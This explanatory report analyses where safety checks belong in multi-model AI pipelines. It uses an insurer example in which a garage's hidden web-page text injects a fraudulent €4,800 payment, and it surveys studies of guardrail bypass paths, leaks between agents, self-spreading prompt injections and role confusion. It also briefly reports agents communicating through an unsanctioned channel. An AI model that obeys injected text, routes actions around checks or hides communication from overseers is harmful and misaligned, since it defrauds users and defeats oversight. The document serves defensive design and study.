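# Central and distributed safety checks in pipelines of AI models

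## What is a compound AI pipeline, and what does it mean to centralize its checks?

A compound AI pipeline chains several calls to AI models, usually with software tools, to do one task. Most of the models are large language models, which take in and produce text, so one model's output can be used directly as the next one's input. Developers add safety checks to stop harmful requests, leaks and actions. They can put the checks in a single place, such as the entrance or the exit, or at every point where text passes between parts.

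Zaharia and colleagues introduced the term "compound AI systems" in a 2024 post from Berkeley Artificial Intelligence Research, a university laboratory. According to *From Standalone LLMs to Integrated Intelligence* (2025), the post described a trend in which better results increasingly came from combined systems rather than single models. *Compound AI Systems Optimization* (2025) adopts the post's definition, a system that tackles a task with multiple interacting components, and notes that the term overlaps with "multi-agent system" and "language model pipeline".

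Developers chain models partly because a model alone cannot look up today's prices or move money. Ordinary software connects the parts. *The Grand Software Supply Chain of AI Systems* (2026) describes how this software calls models in sequence, fetches documents, runs verification passes and routes each request to a suitable model. Dividing the work can also help security. Kim, Liu and colleagues (2026) point out in *The Attack and Defense Landscape of Agentic AI* that using separate models to plan and to carry out the steps allows finer security boundaries between them.

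A handoff occurs when one model passes a task or result to another. In some pipelines, the developer fixes the order of handoffs. In others, a model called the orchestrator divides up the work and delegates parts of it to other models, called subagents. A tool call is a model's request for software to do something, such as run a search, and the tool result is what the software returns. An intermediate output is anything a model or tool produces inside the pipeline that the user does not see directly. The trajectory is the full record of a run, with its messages, tool calls and tool results in order.

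### An insurer's claims pipeline

An imaginary insurer settles car-damage claims with five models in sequence. The intake model turns the claimant's form into a summary. The retrieval model looks up the garage and its prices on the web. The assessment model works out what the insurer owes, the payment model orders a transfer to the garage, and the letter model writes to the claimant. The pipeline has two tools, one for web retrieval and one for payment. If it uses each once, text crosses a boundary ten times.

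| Point | What crosses | Kind of crossing |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Claim form, to the intake model | Entry |
| 2 | Summary, from intake to retrieval | Handoff |
| 3 | Page request, to the web tool | Tool call |
| 4 | Web page, to the retrieval model | Tool result |
| 5 | Findings, from retrieval to assessment | Handoff |
| 6 | Amount owed, from assessment to payment | Handoff |
| 7 | Transfer order, to the payment tool | Tool call |
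| 8 | Confirmation, to the payment model | Tool result |
| 9 | Payment details, from payment to letter | Handoff |
| 10 | Letter, to the claimant | Exit |

In general, a chain of *n* models that makes *c* tool calls has one entry, *n* − 1 handoffs, one exit and 2*c* tool crossings, for a total of *n* + 1 + 2*c* crossings. The total grows quickly with tool use. If the retrieval model opens twenty pages instead of one, the insurer's pipeline has 48 crossings. The total also depends on the layout. The same five models arranged as an orchestrator with four subagents have eight handoffs instead of four, because each subagent receives a task and sends back a result.

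Suppose a dishonest garage owner uses hidden white text on the garage's web page to tell any AI system that reads it to record repairs there as pre-approved at €4,800. This is a prompt injection, which is text that makes a model follow an attacker's instructions. It is an indirect injection because it arrives in a document or tool result rather than being typed by the user.

The claim form is honest, so a check at point 1 correctly lets it through. The hidden instruction comes in at point 4. If the retrieval model copies the figure into its findings, the figure passes through points 5 and 6 looking like any other fact about the claim, and the payment tool sends the money at point 7. A check at point 10 then examines a letter confirming a payment of €4,800. There may be nothing wrong with the letter, and blocking it would not recover the money from the garage.

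A more accurate classifier at either end would not change this, because the entry check runs before the attacker's text enters the pipeline and the exit check runs after the payment.

### What a check can look for

A safety check, or guardrail, is a rule, classifier or model that can allow, alter, flag or block content or an action. *From Governance Norms to Enforceable Controls* (Koch, 2026) reserves the term "runtime guardrail" for mechanisms that intervene while the system is running, which excludes written policies and later audits. *MAS-Guard* (Kachuee, Htut and colleagues, 2026), an Oracle design for systems of one or more agents (models that act through tools), uses four verdicts: "allow" lets the event through, "block" stops it, "reflect" sends feedback to the model so that it can correct course, and "confirm" pauses the run until the user approves.

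The four most common kinds of harm appear at different points in the claims pipeline. A forbidden request, such as one for help forging a repair invoice, is easiest to spot at the entry. Injected instructions can enter through the claimant's attachments at point 1 or a web page at point 4.

Data leaks are harder to assign to a single point in the pipeline. A letter can reveal another customer's details, and so can the page request at point 3, because a web address can carry private data to whoever runs the server. Kim and colleagues describe a real attack of this type, EchoLeak. A malicious document inside a business email passed through an assistant's retrieval system, and sensitive data reached the attacker's server without the user doing anything.

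The last kind is the harmful action, here the transfer at point 7. Koch gives the example of a purchasing agent that may order only from approved vendors and needs a person's approval for any purchase above €5,000. These rules suit a check at this kind of point because they are precise and the software has the relevant facts before it acts. A requirement to rank suppliers fairly is too open-ended for such a check, and Koch assigns it to system design, audits and human review. Precise rules also have gaps, since the dishonest garage's €4,800 would fall below Koch's approval threshold.

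Researchers score a check by its false positive rate, the share of harmless items it blocks, and its miss rate, the share of harmful items it lets through. They usually score a whole pipeline by its attack success rate, the share of attack attempts that achieve the attacker's goal. The miss rate and the attack success rate can differ because the next model may not follow an injection that the check missed.

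### Deciding and enforcing

"Centralized" checking can mean that one authority sets the rules, or that one place inspects the traffic. Network engineers have had terms for this difference since at least *A Framework for Policy-based Admission Control* (Yavatkar, Pendarakis and Guerin, 2000), which describes how routers should handle requests to reserve bandwidth. A policy decision point rules on each request, and a policy enforcement point carries out the ruling. In the simplest arrangement, the enforcement point is in the router. It sends a query to a decision point on a remote server, waits for the answer, and admits or refuses the request.

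The decision point can also sit in the router, beside the enforcement point. Alternatively, a local decision point can give a partial answer while the remote server makes the final decision. A local refusal may then end the process early, but the router must still report it. Yavatkar and colleagues also required the router to consult the server when a request carries no policy information, so that nobody could avoid the rules by omitting it. They expected the central server to suit broad, common policies, and the router to suit fast-changing policies that depend on local conditions.

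An administrator can therefore control the rules centrally either by having a central server decide every case or by writing the rules once and sending a copy to every enforcement point. If we count both methods as central deciding, the insurer has four options.

| | One enforcement point | Many enforcement points |
|---|---|---|
| **One authority sets the rules** | The security team writes the rules, and one gateway applies them | The security team writes the rules, and a check at each crossing applies the ones that matter there |
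| **Each team sets its own rules** | The claims, payments and letters teams write separate rules, and one gateway applies them all | Each team writes and runs its own check around its own model |

A gateway is a server through which the pipeline routes calls to models or tools for inspection. Both options in the middle column are single checkpoints, meaning that all checking happens at one place, though that place may cover more than one crossing. A gateway for tool traffic covers points 3, 4, 7 and 8, while a filter at the entrance covers only point 1.

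MAS-Guard belongs in the top right cell. The application's owner writes a charter for each agent, stating its role, the messages it may accept and the capabilities it may use. A control plane lists the permitted routes between agents. Checks run on user inputs, tool calls, tool results and messages between agents. In Kachuee and colleagues' running example, one agent queries a database and another sends notifications. If the database agent tries to contact the email service directly, a few lines of code can block the attempt without a model judging the message.

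When several checks disagree about one event, MAS-Guard applies the strictest verdict. Any pipeline in the bottom left cell also needs a rule for resolving such disagreements, since three teams' policies will eventually conflict. Outside suppliers also limit what can be checked. If the insurer rents its assessment model as a closed service, it can check inputs at point 5 and outputs at point 6, but it cannot inspect any tool calls the service makes in between.

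### Three older ideas from computer security

*The Protection of Information in Computer Systems* (Saltzer and Schroeder, 1975) lists eight principles for protecting shared computers. One of them, complete mediation, requires the system to check every access to every object, so the system needs a foolproof way to identify the source of each request. The paper also advises being suspicious of shortcuts that remember an earlier approval, because the authority behind it may have changed. A pipeline that checks only its entrance takes this kind of shortcut. It approves a claim at point 1 and relies on that approval at point 7, although a stranger's web page was added to the data in between.

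*Systems Security Foundations for Agentic Computing* (Christodorescu, Fernandes and colleagues, 2025) describes two difficulties in applying the principle to AI agents. First, conventional guards are deterministic, but a model used as a guard is not. It might refuse unauthorized requests 99% of the time, and an attacker can look for the remaining 1%. Second, it is hard to decide where to put the guard. Operating systems have layers with well-defined interfaces between them, whereas an agent goes almost straight from a plain-language request to a tool call. If an agent operates a web browser through clicks and keystrokes, a rule about clicks makes little sense. One system the paper discusses instead applies its rules to the messages between the browser and the website, where the meaning of the same action can be read.

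The end-to-end argument seems to favor a check at the exit. In *End-to-End Arguments in System Design*, Saltzer, Reed and Clark (1984) considered a program that copies a file from one computer to another. The disks, memory and network can all introduce errors. The designer could make every step more reliable, or could compare a checksum (a short number computed from the file's contents) at the two ends and resend the file if the numbers differ. Only the comparison covers every source of error, so the program needs it either way, and perfect reliability along the way adds little.

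"End-to-End Arguments in System Design" describes a network at M.I.T. that verified a checksum on each hop between gateways, which led programmers to assume the network was reliable. But one gateway swapped a pair of bytes about once in every million bytes while copying data internally, where no checksum applied. This corrupted parts of an operating system's source code, and the owners had to repair the files by hand from old printed listings. A pipeline of AI models with a check at each handoff can fail in a similar way if a model distorts a claim and passes on a message that looks normal.

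The analogy is limited, though, because the file program can try again, whereas the insurer may never get its money back. The program can also compare its copy with the original, but no checksum exists for "safe". Saltzer and colleagues called the argument a guideline and warned designers to identify the ends carefully. For the payment, the end is the transfer order at point 7, and the letter at point 10 is a separate end. The insurer could bring the two closer together by writing the letter first and paying last.

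The argument also allows early checks for efficiency. If a network loses one message in a hundred, a file of 100 messages arrives whole only about 37% of the time (0.99 to the power of 100), so some repair along the way avoids many retries. Similarly, an entry check that rejects a forbidden request saves the insurer from running five models on it.

The closest precedent for central rules with local checks is the distributed firewall. A conventional firewall guards the connection between an organization's network and the internet, and treats everything inside as trusted. *Distributed Firewalls* (Bellovin, 1999) proposed that administrators still write one central policy, but that each computer enforce its own copy. For example, behind a conventional firewall, outside mail can reach only a designated mail gateway, but any inside machine can contact any other machine's mail program. Under Bellovin's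 scheme, every machine accepts mail only from the gateway, which proves its identity with a cryptographic certificate. An attacker who takes over another inside machine therefore cannot exploit bugs in its neighbors' mail programs. The equivalent for the insurer is a payment model that accepts amounts only from the assessment model. That rule would stop a hijacked retrieval model from ordering a payment directly, but it would not stop a false figure that comes through the assessment model.

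### The case for each arrangement

One argument for a single checkpoint is its simplicity. Saltzer and Schroeder observed that flaws in protection code do not show up in normal use, so people have to find them by close inspection, which is practical only when the mechanism is small. With one checkpoint, the insurer has one piece of software to examine and update, and one log to search after an incident. Bellovin favored distribution but acknowledged that complex filters were often available only for central firewalls, and that detecting intrusions was somewhat harder when every machine had to report to a central site. Distributed enforcement can also fail if a user tampers with the local policy or installs a browser that the policy's author had not thought of. A single checker can provide complete mediation if every path runs through it, but most paths do not run through a lone entry or exit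 filter.

Distributed checks can act at the right moment and use local information. A check at point 4 can catch the hidden instruction before any later model reads it, and a check at point 7 can stop the transfer before the money leaves the account. Bellovin noted that a computer has a record of the connections it requested, while a firewall has to infer them from outward signs. Distributed checking also avoids relying on a central machine whose failure would cut off everyone. Saltzer and Schroeder also offer a principle that supports this approach, which is to minimize shared mechanisms because a mistake in one harms everyone who depends on it.

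Recent work on agents tends to favor checking at the moment of action. *Deontic Policies for Runtime Governance of Agentic AI Systems* (2026) reports that industry has converged on enforcing rules at that point with deterministic software separate from the model, and cites products from Microsoft and Cisco. *Ring-0 by Default* (2026) explains that the separation is needed because a rule in a model's prompt reaches the model alongside the untrusted text it is supposed to control, and that text can override it. The paper adds that a check outside the model must still cover every path.

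Checking actions alone would give the insurer only part of what it needs. Christodorescu and colleagues warn that enforcement at the final tool call can leave gaps, and the dishonest garage example has such a gap. At point 7, the software receives a well-formed order to pay €4,800 to a real garage for a real claim, but the evidence of a problem was on the web page three crossings earlier.

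## How much of a pipeline can one checkpoint see?

Developers often leave their checks where a toolkit or cloud platform puts them by default, so these defaults are a good place to start.

### Where two products place their checks

The OpenAI Agents SDK is a software toolkit for building agents and connecting them into pipelines. According to OpenAI's *Guardrails and human review*, the SDK's input checks run only for the first agent in the chain, and its output checks run only for the agent that produces the final answer. Tool checks run only on the tools the developer attaches them to.

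Suppose the insurer builds its claims pipeline as a single run of this toolkit. An input check covers the claim form at point 1, and an output check covers the letter at point 10. The insurer can attach tool checks to the web tool (points 3 and 4) and the payment tool (points 7 and 8). No check covers the four handoffs at points 2, 5, 6 and 9, because the toolkit processes handoffs separately from ordinary tool calls.

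According to OpenAI's *Guardrails*, the design works this way because input checks are meant for what the user typed and different agents often need different checks. A developer who wants more coverage could start a separate run for each model. Each model would then be both first and last in its own run, so by the same rule its input and output checks should apply at every handoff. The developer's own code would have to carry messages from one run to the next.

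Tool checks are also limited to functions that the developer writes and registers. They don't run on tools that OpenAI hosts, or on the built-in tools for operating a computer, running shell commands and editing files. If the insurer used a hosted search tool instead of its own, the toolkit would run no tool check at point 4, where the dishonest garage's hidden instruction enters.

By default, an input check starts at the same time as the agent it protects. This saves time, but the agent may use a tool before the check flags a problem. This poses little risk to the insurer, whose intake model has no tools. A business whose first agent can move money should change the setting so that the check finishes before the agent starts. OpenAI recommends this whenever starting the agent sooner would be too costly or risky.

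Human approval reaches deeper into the pipeline than the input and output checks. If a developer marks a tool as needing approval, the run pauses before the tool acts, even when the request comes from an agent several handoffs down. The application approves or rejects the request, and the run continues from its saved state. For pipelines in which one agent manages others, OpenAI advises developers to put validation next to the tool that creates the side effect. In the claims pipeline, that means point 7.

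Microsoft Foundry, a cloud platform for building and running agents, has more places to check. Its four "intervention points" are the user's input, the tool call, the tool response and the output. In June 2026 its documentation still marked the two tool points as previews, which customers can try before general release. An administrator chooses a risk to look for, the points to check, and what Foundry should do if it finds that risk.

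Microsoft's *Intervention points* gives indirect prompt injection as an example. Foundry can scan everything a tool sends back before the agent stores any of it, and stop the agent if it detects an attack. This is the right place to catch the hidden text on the garage's page. However, the check works only with the eight tools Microsoft lists, which include its Bing search tools, Azure Functions and browser automation. An administrator can switch on the check for other tools, but it will have no effect.

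The claims pipeline would have roughly the following coverage in the two products.

| Point in the claims pipeline | OpenAI Agents SDK, single run | Microsoft Foundry |
|---|---|---|
| 1: claim form | Input check | User-input check |
| 2, 5, 6, 9: handoffs | None | No point of their own |
| 3, 7: tool calls | Tool check, if the developer attaches one to the insurer's own function | Tool-call check (preview), for supported tools |
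| 4, 8: tool results | Tool check, on the same condition | Tool-response check (preview), for supported tools |
| 10: letter | Output check | Output check |

The Foundry entry for handoffs depends on how the insurer connects its models. If the insurer's code sends one agent's findings to the next as an ordinary prompt, Foundry would presumably scan them as user input. It would then check for the risks an administrator expects from users, and "repairs here are pre-approved at €4,800" is not obviously one of them.

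Foundry's rules for combining settings can also remove coverage, because a guardrail on an agent replaces the one on its underlying model. In one of Microsoft's examples, the model has a check for violent content, and the agent has a stricter one that covers only user input and output. Foundry therefore does not scan the agent's tool calls or tool responses for violence.

Microsoft's *Add a content safety guardrail to a hosted agent* describes a guardrail for hosted agents, which are programs that the customer packages and Microsoft runs. The guardrail screens the prompts the agent receives and the responses it returns. If the developer leaves out the guardrail setting, the agent runs with no content guardrail. If the developer includes the setting but names no policy, Microsoft applies its default policy.

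Central rule-setting can reduce such omissions. Microsoft's *Your Agents Are Running. But Are They Safe and Compliant?* (2026) describes a dashboard where administrators can set safety requirements for a whole organization and find the agents that violate them. It also describes a managed policy engine that sits beneath the guardrails and works across frameworks and clouds. AWS lets a customer make its Bedrock guardrails mandatory for every model call in an account. Bedrock checks the prompt before each call and the response after it, so it checks a handoff whenever the handoff becomes the next model's prompt. AWS acknowledges that the agent's interactions with tools and outside data sources happen outside the model calls that Bedrock checks.

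### Fifteen routes from a decision to an effect

Vendors' documentation describes the traffic a check should receive, but an agent may have ways to act outside that traffic. In *guardscope*, Toyoda, Leung and U (2026) set out to measure how many of an agent's actions a check actually evaluates, using the operating system's record for comparison.

Their analysis starts from the harness, the software around a model that turns its output into actions. They listed 15 paths by which a harness can produce an effect. Many involve a tool server, a program that offers tools to agents through a standard protocol. The harness may reach a tool server over the web protocol HTTP, or run it as a local program and exchange messages with it directly. It may also skip tool servers by launching another program or opening a network connection itself.

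Toyoda and colleagues defined eight designs for placing a check. The baseline has no check, and three designs put a gateway in front of the harness. The simplest of these handles HTTP tool calls but lets the agent make other network connections freely. The next adds forced egress, which blocks outgoing connections that bypass the gateway. The fullest also handles calls to local tool servers.

Three more designs work inside the harness: its own permission system, that system combined with a gateway, and a policy engine that examines the arguments of each tool call. The last design works in the kernel, the core part of the operating system that handles every program's access to files, networks and other programs.

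The researchers worked out one of three outcomes for each pair of path and design. An action is "checked" if it crosses a point where the control makes a decision. It is "bypassed" if it takes effect without crossing such a point. It is "prevented" if something outside the policy stops it, such as a network block. Some outcomes depend on how a customer connects the parts of the system. The three designs inside the harness have identical outcomes, so they share a column here.

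| Path to an effect | HTTP gateway, free egress | Fullest gateway, forced egress | Inside the harness | Kernel |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tool inside the harness, effect only in memory | Bypassed | Bypassed | Checked | Bypassed |
| File or network operation by the harness's own code | Bypassed | Bypassed | Bypassed | Checked |
| Program that the harness launches | Bypassed | Bypassed | Checked | Checked |
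| Background program that outlives the tool call | Bypassed | Bypassed | Bypassed | Checked |
| Direct network connection | Bypassed | Prevented | Bypassed | Checked |
| Request through a local intermediary | Bypassed | Bypassed | Bypassed | Checked |
| HTTP call to a tool server | Checked | Checked | Checked | Checked |
| Call to a local tool server over pipes | Bypassed | Checked | Checked | Checked |
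| Call to a local tool server by other means | Bypassed | Checked | Checked | Checked |
| Tool that itself calls a tool server | Depends | Depends | Bypassed | Checked |
| Delegation to another agent | Depends | Depends | Depends | Checked |
| Job handed to a scheduler | Bypassed | Bypassed | Bypassed | Depends |
| Model output acted on without a tool call | Bypassed | Depends | Bypassed | Checked |
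| Protocol request other than a tool call | Depends | Depends | Bypassed | Checked |
| Request from a tool server back to the harness | Bypassed | Bypassed | Bypassed | Checked |

The simplest gateway checks one path unconditionally, and adding forced egress blocks a second. The fullest gateway checks three paths. A check inside the harness covers five, and one in the kernel covers 13, so no single position provides complete mediation of the agent's actions.

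The coverage of the insurer's checks would therefore depend on how the pipeline's parts are connected, which its security team might never look at. A simple gateway checks the transfer order at point 7 if the payment tool is an HTTP server. If an engineer later replaces that server with a local program for speed, the same order reaches the bank without passing through the gateway. The web page at point 4 also bypasses the gateway if the retrieval model's harness downloads it with its own code.

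### What each position can read

A kernel check covers a wide range of activity but provides very little information about what that activity means. A gateway can read a tool request, including the tool's name and arguments, and a permission system in the harness can read both the request and the session's context. A kernel check observes low-level operations, such as a program opening a file or contacting an address. It cannot identify which tool or session an operation belongs to, and its records include programs unrelated to the agent.

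During the payment, a kernel check might detect the claims software sending encrypted data to the bank's server. A rule forbidding contact with unknown servers could help prevent a leak, but no rule at that level could compare €4,800 with the garage's estimate.

Five of the 15 paths bypass every design outside the kernel: direct operations by the harness's own code, requests through local intermediaries, scheduled jobs, background programs, and requests that a tool server sends back. Toyoda and colleagues conclude that combining the designs outside the kernel gives a check more information but not more coverage. For example, a permission system and a gateway together can examine a tool call as the harness issues it and as the server receives it, but a background program bypasses both.

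The conclusion holds for those five paths, but it is too broad as general advice. Adding forced egress to a permission system in the harness protects another path, because it blocks direct network connections that the permission system lets through. A gateway may also catch a tool that calls a tool server, depending on the wiring. The researchers mark that path as conditional for a gateway alone but as bypassed for a harness check and a gateway together, although the combination should do at least as well as the gateway alone.

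### Testing the map against the kernel's record

To test these predictions, the researchers set up all eight designs on cloud servers and ran the same script of 15 actions (distinct from the 15 paths) through a harness called Pi. Seven of the actions were tool calls, and the other eight included writing files, launching programs, reading credentials and opening network connections. The harness replayed recorded instructions without a model, so the actions were the same every time.

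A sensor called Tracee recorded what the kernel did during each run. Toyoda and colleagues treated this record as the ground truth and checked each control's log against it. If a control logged a refusal, they looked in the kernel record for signs that the action had happened anyway. Before measurement began, their software issued one forbidden action and waited until the control refused it. Without that step, a control that was still starting up would have looked like one that missed everything.

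The runs matched the predictions for the actions they covered. The simplest gateway, which used Microsoft's Agent Governance Toolkit, recorded decisions only for HTTP tool calls. Forced egress stopped the two direct network connections, and the fullest gateway also covered calls to local tool servers. A permission system and a gateway together checked all seven tool calls, but the other eight actions took effect without any policy decision. The simplest gateway produced the same results on a second harness, OpenClaw, which suggests that the results depend on the gateway's position and not on something specific to the first harness, Pi.

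The kernel product, ActPlane, produced nearly the reverse result. It checked seven of the eight other actions and killed one of them, a program launch. It missed the eighth, a network message, because of a documented gap, and it missed all seven tool calls. A kernel check could observe tool calls only if its developers attached a monitoring routine to the operations that carry them, and ActPlane's routines did not cover those operations. Thirteen paths is therefore the most that a kernel product could cover, and the one product tested covered far fewer.

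Between them, ActPlane and the harness-plus-gateway design would have checked 14 of the 15 actions, though the researchers did not run them together. ActPlane was awkward to deploy because it loaded on only one of the three Linux kernel versions that the researchers tried.

The experiment's script exercised only four of the 15 paths, so most of the table, including every conditional entry, rests on analysis. The list of paths came from discussions between the researchers and two AI models and may be incomplete. The study measured only whether a control evaluated an action, so a control that approved every payment, including the fraudulent one for €4,800, would count as having checked them all.

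Even so, the results matter for products already in use. Toyoda and colleagues sorted dozens of existing systems into their eight designs, mostly from documentation, and found that gateways were the largest group. They classed Foundry's routed tools with the simplest gateways. Microsoft has since strengthened this setup for some customers. In *What's new in Microsoft Foundry*, Brady (2026) announced the general release of controls on where hosted agents can send traffic. These controls act as forced egress if the customer sets a restrictive list of destinations.

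Agents may also find undocumented channels. In August 2026, the evaluator METR reported that supposedly isolated OpenAI agents had communicated through an unsanctioned message board.

### Private data behind a clean answer

Guardscope covers actions, but models also pass text to one another, and that text can contain information that never appears in an action or a final answer. *AgentLeak* (El Yagoubi, Badu-Marfo and Al Mallah, 2026) describes a scheduling agent in a healthcare workflow that returned an unobjectionable appointment confirmation but had already sent the patient's complete medical record to another agent verifying the booking.

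The researchers built 1,000 test tasks in healthcare, finance, law and corporate work to find out how common this is. Each task came with a store of private information, typically 29 items such as diagnoses, account numbers and salaries. Two experts in the field judged that the task needed only about three of them. Five models attempted every task twice, once as a single agent and once as a coordinator working with a second agent. Excluding 21 failed or incomplete runs left 4,979 traces, each containing both attempts.

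A trace counted as leaking if an unneeded private item appeared in the final answer, in a message between the agents or in their shared memory. The detector searched for planted markers and for patterns such as card numbers. It also used a small language model to spot paraphrases, and this model accounted for 82% of the detected leaks.

| Where private data appeared | Share of traces |
|---|---|
| Final answer, single agent | 43.2% |
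| Final answer, two agents | 27.2% |
| Messages between the two agents | 68.8% |
| Shared memory of the two agents | 46.7% |
| Any of the three two-agent channels | 68.9% |

Dividing the work reduced leaks in the final answers, perhaps partly because the coordinator received more structured instructions. It also created internal messages, which leaked far more often than the answers did.

El Yagoubi and colleagues summarize the result by saying that audits of the final output miss 41.7% of violations, but 41.7% is the share of all traces in which an internal channel leaked and the final answer was clean (2,076 of 4,979). It equals the difference between the 68.9% of traces that leaked somewhere and the 27.2% that leaked in the final answer. About 3,430 traces leaked somewhere, so a perfect check of the final output would have missed about 60% of the leaking traces. Nobody can calculate the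 share of individual violations missed from these data, because the researchers recorded only whether each channel leaked, not how many items it leaked.

Applying the same correction to each model shows a pattern that is not visible in the headline figure. The last column below gives the share of each model's leaking traces that leaked only internally.

| Model | Leaks in final answer | Leaks in messages between agents | Leaking traces an exit check would miss |
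|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 3.3% | 28.1% | 88% |
| GPT-4o | 17.2% | 76.8% | 78% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 26.9% | 67.8% | 61% |
| Mistral Large | 47.5% | 96.2% | 51% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 41.2% | 75.3% | 45% |

Claude 3.5 Sonnet leaked least in both its final answers and its internal messages, yet an exit check would have missed the largest share of its leaking traces. An exit check finds little when a model has learned to give users clean answers. If developers keep improving final answers faster than internal messages, a drop in exit alarms will become weaker evidence about the rest of the pipeline.

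The location of checks mattered more than their number in this experiment. Messages between the agents leaked in 68.8% of traces, and at least one of the three channels leaked in 68.9%, so one perfect check on those messages would have flagged almost every leaking trace. But these pipelines had only two agents, so one link carried all the delegated work. The insurer's five models have four handoffs, and a check at point 2 would not show what the assessment model later sends to the payment model.

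### How much weight the leak rates can bear

The main objection to AgentLeak is that it counts unnecessary sharing between two agents of the same organization as a leak, even if no outsider receives the data. El Yagoubi and colleagues defend this definition by citing data minimization, the legal principle that an organization should use only the personal data a task requires. They also argue that every extra copy gives an attacker another chance to steal the data. They state that they are measuring breaches of data minimization, not disclosures to outsiders.

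An insurer that trusts all its models and secures its logs may reasonably worry less about point 2 than about point 10, but it should still worry about point 3. In a smaller test, with 100 tasks per model, agents put sensitive data that they should have withheld into tool calls in 62% to 86% of tasks, depending on the model. Medical details that the intake model passes on at point 2 could therefore leave the company in a page request.

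The rates also come from a particular set of models and tasks. The experiments ran between October 2025 and January 2026 on models that were already old, such as GPT-4o, and much stronger models have replaced them. The figures also vary widely within the study. In one set of tasks without attacks, four popular agent frameworks leaked through internal messages in only 28% to 35% of cases, compared with 68.8% in the main experiment. El Yagoubi and colleagues attribute this gap to the attacks in the main experiment, but their own breakdown contradicts this, because internal messages there leaked in 69.3% of traces without an attack and 66.3% of traces with a strong one. Ordinary over-sharing seems to cause most of the leaks, and the choice of tasks and setup probably explains the gap.

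In tests, the detector missed about 7% of leaks and wrongly flagged about 5% of harmless passages. The researchers call their rates lower bounds because of the misses, but false alarms push the rates up. An expert who reviewed 100 detected leaks agreed with the detector on 94. Errors of this size could shift the percentages somewhat, but they could hardly explain the gap between 27.2% and 68.8%.

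A separate comparison of defenses provides more direct evidence about checkpoints. On a set of tasks without attacks, a filter on the final output reduced leaks there from 48% to 1%, but leaks in the internal channels stayed at 31%. Instructing the models to protect privacy reduced leaks in the final output to 19% and internal leaks only to 29%.

El Yagoubi and colleagues then moved the filtering inside the pipeline. Their prototype removed private items from messages and shared memory unless the recipient's task required them. Over 120 tasks, internal leaks fell from 31.5% to 2.4%, while the share of tasks completed fell from 78.6% to 73.9%. In most of the lost tasks, the agents had a legitimate need to share data. In 50 other tasks, chosen to study this trade-off, agents completed only 35% to 65% when they were banned from sharing any sensitive data. A filter at a handoff must therefore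 take the next model's task into account. At point 2, it should pass on the garage's name and withhold the claimant's bank details. At point 6, it should let the garage's bank details through because the payment model needs them.

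## How do injected instructions pass from one model to the next?

The internal messages that carry private data through a pipeline can also carry an attacker's instructions. Greshake, Endres and colleagues introduced the concept of indirect prompt injection in *Not what you've signed up for* (2023) and demonstrated it on Bing's chatbot and other systems. They compared processing an untrusted document to running arbitrary code, because a model receives data and instructions as the same kind of text. They also expected injections to spread. An email assistant could read one in an incoming message and forward it to other people, or a model could save it to memory shared by several applications.

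*Prompt Infection* (Lee and Tiwari, 2024) showed how an injection could spread between the models of a single application. The attack text contained tasks for the models and an instruction to repeat the whole text in their replies, so the next model would receive it too. In one test, an agent that read documents picked up the text, a second agent added personal records from a file, and a third wrote code to send the records to the attacker.

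Lee and Tiwari also tried injections that didn't tell agents to copy them. When each agent saw only part of the earlier conversation, these rarely got past the second agent. The self-copying version could spread further, but it stopped spreading if one agent failed to copy it. It succeeded more often on GPT-4o than on the older GPT-3.5, which made more mistakes in copying the text and carrying out the tasks.

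An injection can also spread without copying itself. A model may act on it by asking another model for help, or restate the attacker's claim as its own finding.

### Why a model misjudges who is speaking

A model receives the developer's instructions, the user's request and the results of its tools as one sequence of text. Software inserts role tags to mark where each part came from. Developers train models to obey the user's text and to treat tool results only as information. This training works only if the model relies on the tags to judge the source.

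Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell (2026), in *Prompt Injection as Role Confusion*, found that models can infer the source of a text from its style, even when its role tag marks a different source. They trained probes, which are simple classifiers that read a model's internal activity, on identical web text inside different role tags, so the probes could learn only the effect of the tags. They then tagged text written in a user's style as a tool result. In all four models they examined, the probes still rated the text 76% to 88% likely to be a user's, and never more than 20% likely to be a tool's.

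The model's confusion of injected text with user text also predicted which attacks would work. Ye and colleagues made 1,000 attempts to get a web-reading agent to upload a secret file, varying only the text around the command. Attacks succeeded 2% of the time in the group the probes rated least like user text, and 70% of the time in the group they rated most like it. Simply stating that the command came from the user tended to raise the rating.

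If the software passes one model's message to the next as an ordinary prompt, the tag gives the whole message a user's authority, and nothing marks a sentence that the first model took from a web page. The first model may also have rewritten that sentence in a model's style, which can itself make the next model more likely to trust it. When Ye and colleagues added fake reasoning in the target model's own style to a web page, the success rate of their file-theft attack rose to between 56% and 70%, from 2% or less on most models. In a separate test with harmful requests, rephrasing the fake reasoning in a different style cut the success rate from 61% to 10%.

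Other studies have found that models internally represent some information about a text's role. In *Readable Before Actionable* (2026), a probe distinguished commands that a user wanted carried out from commands that the user had supplied as data. It scored about 0.92, where 0.5 is chance, even after the researchers reversed the usual link between role and formatting. But all the text in that test came from the user, so the result does not show whether a model can separate a colleague's words from an attacker's. In *Instruction Self-Arbitration Is Not a Trust Boundary* (2026), probes identified the labeled source of a text almost perfectly, but further controls tied the signal to formatting rather than to a general representation of where the text came from.

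Models may also be more likely to follow instructions from other agents than from users or documents. Lupinacci, Pironti and colleagues (2025), in *The Dark Side of LLMs*, tried to make 18 models install malware. Seventeen did so when the command came in the user's prompt, 15 when it came in a planted document, and all 18 when it came from another agent. *Benchmarking the Robustness of Agentic Systems to Adversarially-Induced Harms* (2025) reports that hostile agents manipulated other agents much more effectively than fixed text planted in tool results did.

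How often more recent models follow an injected instruction still depends on where it appears. Guo, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Where You Inject Matters*, planted the same harmful instructions in different files that a coding agent would read. An agent running GPT-5.4 followed them 2.6 times as often in documentation files as in code or data files. When attacks failed, the agents in the study mostly ignored the instruction without explicitly rejecting it. A model that silently ignores an injection gives the rest of the pipeline no warning and may still copy the text into its summary.

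A model can also resist every injected command and still accept a lie, such as the dishonest garage's claim of pre-approval. *Authority Bias in Language Models* (2026) points out that training a model to rank instructions by source does not teach it to judge whether factual statements in tool results are true.

### How a summary gains trust

Each handoff can remove more of the evidence that a claim is doubtful. A retrieval model might return "the garage's website describes the repair as pre-approved", and the next model might shorten this to "the repair is pre-approved", which gives a later check no reason to flag it.

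*Safety in Self-Evolving Agents* (2026) calls the loss of information about a text's source "provenance loss". The text then appears to have more authority than its source justifies, which the paper calls "safety attribute laundering". A later check cannot undo this by examining the wording, because the wording no longer shows where the text came from.

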